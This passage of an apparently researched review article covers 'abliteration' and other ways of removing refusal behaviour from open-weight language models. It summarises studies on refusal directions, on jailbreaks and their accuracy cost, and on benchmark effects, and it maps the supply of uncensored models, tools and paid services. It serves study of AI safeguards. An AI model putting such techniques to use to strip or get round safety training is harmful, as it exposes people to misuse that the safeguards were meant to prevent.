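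Hobbyists soon turned the experiment into a way of producing models. According to *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026), a developer known as FailSpy coined "abliteration" in 2024 by combining "ablation" with "obliteration". In science, an ablation is the removal of a part to find out what depends on it. People now also use "abliteration" for later methods that edit the weights without looking for a refusal direction.

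Abliteration is meant to be much more selective than a lobotomy. In preliminary experiments, Arditi and colleagues saw no change in the models' personality apart from refusal, so the edit is unlikely to make a bland model livelier.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues named r the refusal direction for its effect, but said it was unclear what r represents. It might represent harm or danger, which then leads the model to refuse. In that case, removing r would leave the model unable to recognise a harmful request. If r represents only the act of declining, the edited model might still recognise the harm and answer anyway.

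Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for the second possibility. They looked at requests that models had handled wrongly, either refusing harmless ones or answering harmful ones. Activations at the end of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the point where the reply begins grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. A model could therefore refuse a harmless request even when its earlier activations grouped with those for other harmless requests.

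This allowed Zhao and colleagues to calculate a harmfulness direction as well as a refusal direction. Adding either one can make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

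A reader of the researchers' account objected that "No" is an answer, not a refusal. If the refusal direction made the model say "No" to a question it was willing to answer, perhaps the direction doesn't represent refusal either. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may be shallower than its name suggests and mostly make the model produce the words it has learned to refuse with. They considered it an open question whether models have any deeper concept of declining to answer.

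The separation also seems to survive fine-tuning. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the internal signal of harmfulness barely changed. The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but stopped acting on the difference. Abliteration may have the same effect, but it edits the model directly, and this experiment tested only fine-tuning. *HARC* (2026) also reports that harmfulness and refusal are separable directions.

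### One direction or several

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. They may lack the knowledge, the request may be incomplete, or the task may be one that only a person could do. If a single direction controlled all of these refusals, removing it could also make a model less likely to say it doesn't know something.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals due to safety. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set had a question about something that doesn't exist or that nobody could verify, a request that the model should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. They then calculated a direction for each kind of refusal in six models.

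Researchers compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The toy direction (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.6 with the horizontal direction (1, 0), or an angle of 53 degrees. The directions for knowledge and safety had similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 where they were most alike, so they overlapped heavily there.

The overlap was also lopsided. A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from a model's activations identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. One trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that the model first commits to refusing and later determines the grounds. This plausibly explains why different refusals can share a mechanism and still sound different.

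*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 11 categories, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete requests and over-refusal. In Gemma 2, most pairs of directions had similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were almost at right angles. The paper treats this as evidence against a single refusal direction. But two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, so a similarity of 0.5 also shows that the directions have a lot in common. Some of that overlap may come from the method, since most of the calculations used the same harmless requests for comparison.

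Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma 2 made it refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones, but the style of refusal varied. One direction made the model emphasise that it was not human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others led to warnings about harm or the law. In the researchers' analysis, the directions shared a core of internal features, with additional features for particular subjects and styles.

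Removing directions gave less uniform results. Without the safety direction, models largely stopped refusing for safety reasons but still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A direction calculated from all 11 categories together suppressed refusal much more broadly, eliminating 70% to 87% of refusals of the test requests in the three models. So the original finding still holds for controlling refusal, but "a single direction" oversimplifies how models represent it.

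Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, go further and argue that refusal depends on several separate mechanisms. They used a program to search for directions that cause refusal when added, prevent it when removed, and leave answers to harmless requests alone, instead of comparing averages. In every model they tested, the program found regions of such directions, which they call cones. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in non-negative amounts. The cones had up to five dimensions, and larger Qwen models seemed to support larger cones.

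Finding many directions that work doesn't prove that there are many mechanisms. Even directions at right angles can affect each other, because each layer of the model transforms the output of earlier ones. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction weakened another later in the model, so they looked for directions that did not affect each other in this way, and found several. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, removing more of these together suppressed refusal further, and removing four or more worked better than removing the direction calculated from averages.

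This is fairly strong evidence that at least some models have more than one mechanism for refusal. But the program searched for directions that produce a certain result, and the model may rarely use some of them. Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether the model uses one of these directions and found that an ordinary prompt with a specially chosen ending could suppress it. They acknowledge that all their searches used the same sample answers as targets, which might have kept the program from finding truly distinct mechanisms.

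Researchers also disagree about whether removing a few directions is enough to stop over-refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that the activations of wrongly refused requests spread over more dimensions than those of harmful ones, and warns that removing a few directions may miss part of the cause. Yet when Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, over-refusal fell almost to zero. Both results can be true. Requests about killing a computer process and writing a villain differ in many ways, so their activations would naturally be spread out, but they could still lead to refusal through the same direction.

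Much of the dispute is about the difference between how a model represents refusal and what controls it. The studies of representation show convincingly that models represent refusal in many ways, while the editing experiments show that in many models one direction largely controls whether the model refuses. In other models, a single edit leaves many refusals in place. Nearly all of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the largest models may be organised differently.

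Kissane and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, the refusal direction from the chat model also worked in the base model, so safety training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already produced. In LLaMA 1, removing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing, although the same kind of edit worked on its chat version. They write that such models "almost seem to be lobotomized by fine-tuning", meaning that training replaced much of the mechanism behind refusal, not that it made the model less intelligent.

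### Automated tools

The original method left several choices to the person doing the editing, and a poor choice could leave refusals in place or damage the model. Later tools automated those choices, so a user no longer needs to understand the research to apply it. The tools try many versions of an edit and keep one that reduces refusals while changing other answers as little as possible. Some remove several directions. Others adjust the weights until the model processes harmful requests much as it does harmless ones, without calculating a direction.

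The developer of one of these newer methods says that removing a direction works well on older models but increasingly fails on recent ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this claim with 972 harmful requests on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release. After edits that removed directions, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower than the older model's to 37 points higher. With the newer method, the difference ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher.

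Removal has become harder for some models but not for newer models in general. The result of comparing an older model with a newer one could also depend on the test. With the older methods, the newer Gemma model seemed harder to edit than its predecessor only because of a set of requests for malicious code. It was easier to edit on public test sets. Young ran the newer method only once on most models, so the individual comparisons are uncertain.

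Automation also makes it easier to mistake a change of wording for a change of behaviour. Many tools count a refusal only when a short reply contains certain phrases, then select the edit that produces the fewest refusals. Young compared these counts with a separate model's judgments of the replies. The two measures agreed on average but differed by about 7 percentage points for a typical model. A tool can therefore count almost no refusals even when the model still declines in other words.

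## What refusal removal does to a model's abilities

Refusal removal makes part of the lobotomy claim testable. If safety training suppressed a model's abilities and removing refusals lifts that suppression, the edited model should score higher than the original on ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics and general knowledge. The original rarely refuses these tasks, so a higher score would reflect capability and not just willingness to answer.

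### Scores before and after

Arditi and colleagues ran this comparison when they introduced the method. The table shows the largest model from each of the five model families they tested, with its score before the edit followed by its score after. MMLU covers dozens of academic subjects, ARC contains school science questions, and GSM8K contains grade-school math problems. TruthfulQA contains questions to which a popular answer is false.

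| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

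On average, the five models lost 0.4 points on MMLU, stayed level on ARC and gained 0.3 points on GSM8K, so the predicted rise did not happen. The biggest gain in the table is 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Excluding TruthfulQA, only two of the 13 models had any score outside the 99% confidence interval of the original model's score.

These tests may slightly underestimate how much the edit harms a model's abilities. Arditi and colleagues ran them without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's reply, as a public leaderboard did at the time. They had calculated the refusal direction from activations at those markers, so removing it might have a larger effect in a real conversation, where the markers are present.

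The models people download are often made with less care than those made by research teams. By 2026, one abliterated version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had about 216,000 downloads, although its publisher described the method as crude. It scores 83.78% on MMLU, compared with 84.44% for the original. It lost 1.4 points in the humanities and gained half a point in a mixed group of other subjects. These differences are small enough that some or all may be noise, and there is again no sign of a suppressed ability coming back.

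Flat scores after abliteration are evidence against one version of the lobotomy claim, that the model still has its abilities but the refusal mechanism keeps it from using them. They don't rule out other damage from post-training, because abliteration leaves the rest of that training in place and can't restore a skill that safety training overwrote.

Detecting that kind of damage requires a copy of the model from before the safety training. Huang and colleagues had one when they measured a 31-point loss in a reasoning model. A useful next experiment would be to abliterate the damaged model. If its mathematical performance recovered, the refusal mechanism had been interfering with it; otherwise, the training had probably changed something else.

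### Why truthfulness falls

Unlike the other scores, which stayed flat, TruthfulQA scores fell after refusal removal, the opposite of what the lobotomy claim implies. All five models in the table lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points, and the popular Qwen3.5-27B edit lost more. Its score for picking the one true answer from a list fell from 40.27% to 34.52%, or 47 fewer correct answers out of 817. The share of probability it gave to true answers fell from 58.25% to 51.39%.

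Arditi and colleagues suggest that the test covers subjects close to those that models refuse, since its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. A correct answer also often has to reject what the question assumes, which is a little like refusing. For example, one question asks whether juice fasts can detoxify the body, and the correct answer is that there is no scientific evidence for this. If the same internal signal helps a model decline a dangerous request and reject a popular myth, removing it would weaken both abilities. Son and colleagues found that safety refusals and "I don't know" refusals overlap heavily, which makes a shared signal more plausible, though they tested questions that nobody could answer rather than misleading ones.

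Alternatively, the edit might make a model more agreeable in general, so that it drifts towards whatever people usually say. If closeness to refusal is the cause, the losses should be concentrated in the sensitive categories, while a general drift should also affect questions about food or the weather. The overall scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Crude editing may account for some of the larger drop in Qwen3.5-27B, but general damage doesn't explain the overall pattern well, because it should have lowered MMLU scores too. Arditi and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which researchers removed safeguards by fine-tuning instead of direct editing, and TruthfulQA scores still fell. The drop is therefore probably related to the removal of refusal itself.

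It is less clear what users would notice. Both comparisons scored the probabilities that models assigned to prewritten answers, so they don't measure how often an edited model states a falsehood in conversation.

### Large losses in mathematics

The choice of tool can matter more than the decision to remove refusals. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared four tools on 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Not every tool worked on every model, and only three models had test scores from both before and after the edit. These are their GSM8K scores:

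| Model | Original | Automated search | First single-pass tool | Second single-pass tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | 40.1% | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 48.3% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9% | 52.1% | 72.4% | 70.5% |

The automated tool tries 50 versions of an edit and keeps the one that does best on its own measures. It lowered the Yi model's score by 18.8 points, far more than chance could explain. The single-pass tools calculate one edit and apply it. One of them raised the same model's score by 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error.

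The edit that did so much harm to the Yi model's mathematics lowered its MMLU score by only 1.6 points. Young suggests that the parts of the model involved in refusal may overlap with those it uses for mathematical reasoning. A simpler explanation is that a GSM8K problem takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. The scoring also required the final answer to be in a strict format, so a change of format could explain some of the loss, as it did for GPT-4's code in June 2023.

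The single-pass tools look better in the table, but Young reported the remaining refusals only for the automated tool. The single-pass tools may have done less damage partly because they removed fewer refusals. Young also ran each edit only once.

For the automated tool, Young measured how much each edit changed a model's behaviour on harmless prompts, using a quantity called KL divergence:

KL = sum over all tokens of P × log(P / Q)

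P is the probability the original model gives a token of being first in its reply, and Q is the edited model's probability for the same token. The KL divergence is 0 if the two models give identical probabilities. Across eight models, those that changed more also tended to keep more of their refusals, with a correlation of 0.87. DeepSeek 7B had a KL divergence of 0.043 and still refused 16 of 100 harmful requests, while Qwen2.5 7B had a KL divergence of 1.646 and still refused 42. The edit can therefore change a model's behavior considerably and still leave many of its refusals in place.

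Losses as large as the Yi model's may be unusual, since each of the 42 edited models in Young's November 2026 study changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points in its average score on five tests.

### Compliance without competence

Removing refusals could still improve results on tasks that the original model sometimes refuses. Security work is a good place to look for such gains, because legitimate requests there often resemble criminal ones.

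In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) tested three small Qwen models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on 30 authorised security tasks such as repairing vulnerable code and classifying reported flaws. They removed the refusal direction while the models ran, without permanently editing the weights. The average score rose from 0.46 to 0.50 out of 1. Each model also received ten misuse requests that it should have refused. Unsafe compliance rose from 3 of the 30 replies to 14.

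Even the small gain is doubtful. Removing a random direction brought the score to 0.47 and reduced refusals of the security tasks from 17% to 11%, as much as removing the refusal direction did. In a pilot with fewer prompts, removing the refusal direction lowered the scores of all three models. There was also little to gain, because if the original models refused 17% of the tasks and scored 0.46 overall, refusals could explain less than a third of the points they missed.

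David and Gervais got a much larger improvement by fine-tuning the models on 240 examples of authorised security work, which raised the average score to 0.87. The models no longer refused any of the security tasks, and unsafe compliance was only 0.13. This suggests that the models' main limitation had been lack of practice rather than refusal. But automatic rules scored the answers, and the models may partly have learned what kind of answer those rules rewarded. On four repair tasks that the researchers checked by running the code, the fine-tuned model passed two, while the original and the version without its refusal direction each passed one.

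A model's size also limits what refusal removal can achieve. Carleo and colleagues tested whether programming models could insert vulnerabilities into code. The 3-billion-parameter model refused at most 7% of the requests before abliteration, so the procedure hardly changed it. It still did worse than the larger abliterated models, often because it understood the instruction but could not make the change. Abliteration did help the 14-billion-parameter model, for which refusal had been an obstacle.

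Removing refusals helps most clearly with harmless requests that the original model wrongly refuses. Such refusals fell significantly in 41 of the 42 models that Young edited for the November 2026 study.

### The jailbreak tax

An uncensored model can also seem more intelligent compared with a jailbroken one. Many people first get around refusals with jailbreaks, and some jailbreaks make a model's answers much worse.

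Measuring this is difficult, because few people can judge whether an answer to a dangerous request is any good, and testers rarely have a version of the model without refusals for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers. They took Llama 3.1 models and used either a system prompt or fine-tuning to make them refuse mathematics or biology. Then they tried eight kinds of jailbreak and calculated

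jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. This separates the quality of the answers from how often the jailbreak works.

The 70-billion-parameter model originally got 93.9% of GSM8K problems right. In the most damaging jailbreak, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the original model complies. With a system prompt forbidding mathematics, this jailbreak had a tax of 91%, meaning accuracy fell to about 8%. The highest tax in the study was 92%. There was no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how much it reduced accuracy.

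Nikolić and colleagues also found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy in a model with real safety training. They rewrote mathematics problems, replacing the objects to be counted with bombs or other alarming things, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. Two of the jailbreaks got answers to more than 99% of the problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26% compared with versions about unicorns and magic potions. They used the unicorn versions to check that strange wording alone did not cause the drop.

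Undoing the refusal directly caused little or no loss of accuracy. When a system prompt had told the model to refuse, a further instruction to answer restored its full accuracy. When fine-tuning had taught it to refuse, more fine-tuning largely reversed this. Nikolić and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax in their experiments was small at most, since otherwise no method could have recovered the original accuracy. This conclusion is slightly less certain for fine-tuning, because the researchers retrained the model on correct answers, which might also have taught it some mathematics.

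In a direct test for damage, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 83.6% on MMLU's humanities and social science questions before it was fine-tuned to refuse mathematics, and 84.6% afterward. Learning to refuse mathematics did no visible harm to its performance in those subjects. This test was milder than Huang and colleagues' because it used multiple-choice questions and a model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

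More capable models may lose less of their ability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports the average effect of 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, lost about 5 points or less on four of five tests, but fell from 97.0% to 73.2% on the fifth. The others typically did about as well as an unjailbroken model one or two levels below them. Many of these jailbreaks disguise the request, and stronger models are better at working out what it means. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger Llama models, so the pattern may depend on the jailbreaks or on how much the models differ in capability.

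Abliteration leaves the prompt alone, so it avoids the loss of performance that jailbreak prompts can cause. If someone switches from an elaborate jailbreak to an abliterated model and gets much better answers, the jailbreak could have caused the whole difference. The improvement doesn't show that safety training made the model stupid, because the original model might do just as well on any question it was willing to answer.

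### Changes in judgment

Most benchmarks measure whether a model finds the right answer, so they can miss changes in how it handles questions with no clear right answer.

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes by comparing a Gemma and a Qwen model with abliterated versions of the same models. Each model read analysts' briefings and a debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then chose whether to bet on the share price going up or down. The test covered 60 companies over 18 weeks, and each model made every decision five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions across the four models. None of the models ever refused, so any difference between the original and abliterated versions was a side effect of abliteration.

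Both abliterated models were more optimistic than the originals. On identical evidence, the edited Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. Fafuła had predicted this before collecting the data. The models also had to write a sentence admitting the weakness of their decision, and the edited versions used fewer words expressing doubt. Gemma's rate fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per 100 words and Qwen's from 3.5 to 1.3. The drop in doubt words is a more tentative result, because Fafuła settled the list of words after the models had run.

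After the edit, stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by 0.109 in Qwen but fell slightly, by 0.008, in Gemma, which doesn't fit the idea that the edit made both models bolder. Their optimism also isn't quite the same as the agreeableness that might explain the TruthfulQA scores, since the models had read arguments for both sides and had nobody in particular to agree with.

The optimism did not make the predictions more accurate, since every model did about as well as a coin flip. The main Warsaw index rose by 15.4% over the period, which favored bets on rises. With large companies, the abliterated Gemma gained an average of 0.57% in weeks when the market rose and lost 0.61% in weeks when it fell, while the original stayed close to zero in both. A tester who looked only at the rising weeks would have wrongly concluded that removing refusals made Gemma a better investor.

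Arditi and colleagues saw no change in personality in their preliminary experiments, but a shift of this size would be hard to spot in a handful of conversations. Fafuła's results are good evidence that these two edited models differ from the originals in more than refusal. They are weaker evidence about abliteration in general, because the same publisher made both edits and the models did only one kind of task. Fafuła also didn't test a random edit of similar size, which would have shown whether the optimism came from removing refusal or from changing the weights in any way.

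Some differences have nothing to do with the weights. Fafuła had to discard the first results for the abliterated Gemma because the download included an outdated template, the file that arranges instructions and messages into the format a model expects. The template garbled the instructions without producing an error. A user whose software sent messages in the same form would have had the same problem, and could easily have blamed it on the removal of refusals.

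## The supply of uncensored models

Published counts of uncensored models range from about 3,500 to more than 15,000. Most of the difference comes from what people count, though the number is also growing fast.

Most uncensored models are on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Each upload has its own set of files, called a repository, and one uncensored model can end up in dozens of repositories. After someone uploads an edited model, other people make compressed copies that store each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a compressed copy can run on a good laptop. People also merge several models into one.

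### Why the counts differ

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts original uncensored models separately from copies. Researchers at the AI security company searched Hugging Face by keyword and went through the pages of prolific uploaders. They found 17,727 candidate repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and had GPT-5 sort them. It rejected 30% as false matches. Of the remaining 12,360, 3,471 (28%) were original uncensored models, 8,164 were compressed copies, 547 were merges and 178 were datasets. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown.

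The 8,608 repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* include copies and merges. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for terms such as "uncensored" and "abliterated", but also "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed". The search probably picked up some role-play models that still refuse requests, and it would have missed uncensored models whose pages use none of these terms.

Other counts focus on abliterated models. Hugging Face listed about 600 in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). An online catalogue lists more than 15,000, from over 3,600 authors. Its count is higher partly because it includes every repackaged copy, and it also includes some fine-tuned models. The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) found that abliterated models now outnumber models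 uncensored in other ways. When NCITE (2026) demonstrated uncensored models to members of Congress in April 2026, Representative Andrew Ogles said most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access".

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the broadest definition, counting any model without effective safeguards, even if nobody has removed them.

| Source | Data up to | Count | What it includes |
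|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Models without safeguards: 8,647 compressed copies, and some models that nobody had modified |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories that match keywords, including copies and merges |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | 3,471 originals, plus copies, merges and datasets |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models only |
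| Online catalogue | 2026 | Over 15,000 | Abliterated models, including copies |

The best estimate of how many times someone has uncensored a model and published the result is probably 3,471, though it is now out of date. All of these numbers are small compared with Hugging Face as a whole, which had more than two million models by September 2025.

### Models that carry no label

A keyword search can't find an uncensored model if its page doesn't mention the change. Lin and colleagues looked instead at how models are related. A model fine-tuned on harmful text or compressed from an uncensored model is probably uncensored.

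They collected 17,104 models and 1,309 training datasets and linked each one to whatever it came from. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored, another 1,218 as censored, and 171 of the datasets. Then they trained a neural network to label the rest. The network starts with a list of numbers summarising each page, and updates it using the pages linked to it:

new summary of v = sum over linked pages u of α(v,u) × W × (summary of u)

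Here α(v,u) is the weight that page u gets in the new summary of page v, and W is a table of numbers that transforms each summary. The network learns both from the labelled examples. The summary of an almost empty page thus includes information from its relatives' pages. One model's page had no information on whether the model had safeguards, but it listed a training dataset known to contain harmful text. When the researchers tested the model, it answered 93% of harmful prompts.

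The network correctly classified 98.9% of the labelled models, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching. But the researchers had mostly labelled models from what their pages said, so this test shows less about how well the network classifies models whose pages don't say whether they are uncensored. As a better check, the researchers gave 55 harmful prompts to 84 of the models identified as uncensored. These models answered 69.3% of the prompts on average, while 22 censored models answered 23.1%.

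The method probably still misses many models that don't have words such as "uncensored" or "NSFW" in their name or on their page, because most of the 17,104 candidates came from searching Hugging Face for such words.

The broad definition also inflates the study's download figures. Seven of its ten most-downloaded "uncensored" models are original releases from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI. These models had little or no safety training to remove. One of them, Mistral's first 7-billion-parameter base model, had almost 20 million downloads. Together the seven account for about 40% of all downloads in the study, and those downloads are almost no evidence of demand for models without refusals.

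### How much the modified models answer

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts to see whether they would answer, since a model's label doesn't prove that it will. The modified models were mostly recent, came from the main families and could run on high-end home hardware. Sokhansanj had DeepSeek-R1 draft the prompts, then revised them by hand. The prompts included requests for criminal instructions, racist or sexist claims, historical falsehoods, and ways to break European or Chinese rules on AI. Nearly all were plain requests rather than jailbreaks.

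GPT-5 judged the replies, and a partial answer counted as compliance. In a sample of 300 replies, GPT-5 and Sokhansanj agreed on whether the model had complied 99.7% of the time. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the prompts on average and the modified ones with 80.0%. For harmful instructions, such as writing a script for a phishing scam, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. It rose least for prompts asking for biased content. About 3% of the modified models' replies were errors or nonsense, while the unmodified models produced none.

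Larger models weren't consistently more compliant. A 14-billion-parameter model ranked sixth, above several much bigger ones, and the most compliant model was a merge.

The difference between 19.2% and 80.0% is large enough to show that most of these modifications work, but the exact figures depend heavily on which prompts and models were tested. Nearly half of the prompts concerned Chinese rules, and some were harmless by most other standards, such as a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence. Also, not all of the 20 modified models were made from the five unmodified ones. One of those five, a DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the prompts, while the others complied with at most 18%.

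Lin and colleagues made a more direct comparison, testing 12 models made by each of four methods along with the models they came from. This table shows the share of harmful prompts that got a reply without any of 227 stock refusal phrases:

| Method | Source models | Resulting models |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Abliteration | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
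| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Compression makes little difference, so the thousands of compressed copies probably behave much like the models they came from. An "uncensored" model may still refuse a fifth to a third of unsafe requests.

### A few busy accounts

Many people make uncensored models, but a few accounts make most of the compressed copies. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers on Hugging Face, 61% of whom had published a single uncensored model, and at least 1,011 accounts that repackage other people's models. Only 24% of producers also repackage models. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The busiest describes itself as a team, uses a partly automated process, and takes requests from the public.

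Downloads are similarly concentrated. The results in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* show that the top five of 1,303 accounts had over 60% of downloads, and the top 20 had 85.8%. The abstract mistakenly attributes the 60% share to the top 5% of providers, which would be about 65 accounts.

The supply is harder to disrupt than this suggests. The second-largest copier, with 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but the company says copies of those models remain available elsewhere.

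### Downloads and users

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across all 8,608 repositories. A single ordinary model, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model, had 38.4 million.

Neither figure is a number of people. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. Automated tests and bots may request the same files many times, and a user who rents a new cloud machine may have to download the model again. But a company can also download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, though it has internal records with duplicates removed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of open models in general, used those records and described the public counts as less precise.

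It is hard even to tell whether people mostly download compressed or full-quality versions. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* attributes only 10.1% of downloads to compressed models, although these make up 47.5% of repositories. The study probably missed many compressed downloads, because Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and treated unlabelled models as uncompressed. The busiest account had 21.5% of all downloads in the study, and 10a Labs describes it as a maker of compressed copies. The paper's conclusion that people prefer full-quality versions is therefore doubtful.

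### From a new release to an application

After a developer releases an open-weight model, somebody removes its refusals, other people compress the result, and programmers build it into applications. With an automated tool released in late 2025, removing the refusals takes little more than typing a command, and WYSU reports that the process can take only a few minutes.

10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. The remaining 155 or so a month were made in other ways, so production would probably have grown without the tool, though much less. At the early 2026 pace, the number of originals would nearly double by December.

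None of these studies gives a typical delay between a model's release and its first uncensored copy, but some evidence suggests that it is short. One producer used the automated tool on models from 72 families in 79 days, or almost one family a day. Sokhansanj also found that uploads jumped after major releases such as Llama 2 and Mistral's first models in 2023, which suggests that people were ready to modify new models as they appeared.

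The number of applications depends more on how easy the models are to install than on how many exist. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. People created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began months before the automated tool came out. Instructions for 43% of the projects mention Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the projects use one family of models by Eric Hartford, who published some of the early uncensored models. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's availability through Ollama.

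Counts of applications vary for much the same reason as counts of models. Lin and colleagues had found only 229 applications on GitHub by mid-2025. They checked each one by hand and required it to run on an uncensored model, while 10a Labs also included projects that merely recommend one.

### Whose models people modify

Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each account for roughly 30% of the uncensored repositories in 10a Labs' data, followed by Google's Gemma and Mistral's models with about 10% each. Llama's share largely dates from 2024. Chinese models made up 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025, and have stayed between 43% and 51% since then.

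People who remove refusals seem to modify whatever models are popular, rather than preferring Chinese ones. Lambert and Brand tracked modified models of every kind, excluding copies compressed for home use, and found that Qwen's share of new ones rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. If anything, Qwen is less dominant among uncensored models than among modified models in general. The most prolific maker of uncensored models draws 61% of its base models from Chinese families, but two other leading producers mostly use Western ones.

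Uncensored models also tend to be small. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was 8.1 billion parameters, and a model of that size fits on a good gaming graphics card even without compression. Such models are far less capable than those behind the leading chatbots, so people who switch to an uncensored model often get more answers, but from a weaker system.

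### Paid services

People can also pay a company to run an uncensored model for them, and some companies specialise in this. Uncensored models were rare on general-purpose hosting services in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for access to language models.

Venice.ai offers 144 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several that it advertises as uncensored. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai hired Hartford to make an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Venice.ai says this version refuses 2.2% of requests. Volunteers then made 73 repackaged copies of the model, as they do with hobbyists' models. Venice.ai charges $0.20 per million input tokens for its general uncensored model and $0.50 for one designed for role-play. It also sells access to a version of the Chinese model GLM 4.7 Flash from which someone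 removed the refusals with the automated tool.

Lin and colleagues looked for smaller services by searching directories of AI websites. They checked settings pages, user discussions and network traffic, and confirmed that 52 websites ran on uncensored open-weight models. Erotic role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 of them. About 71% charged users through subscriptions or credits. Nearly half used at least one model whose licence restricts commercial use, so the models' makers may have earned nothing from them.

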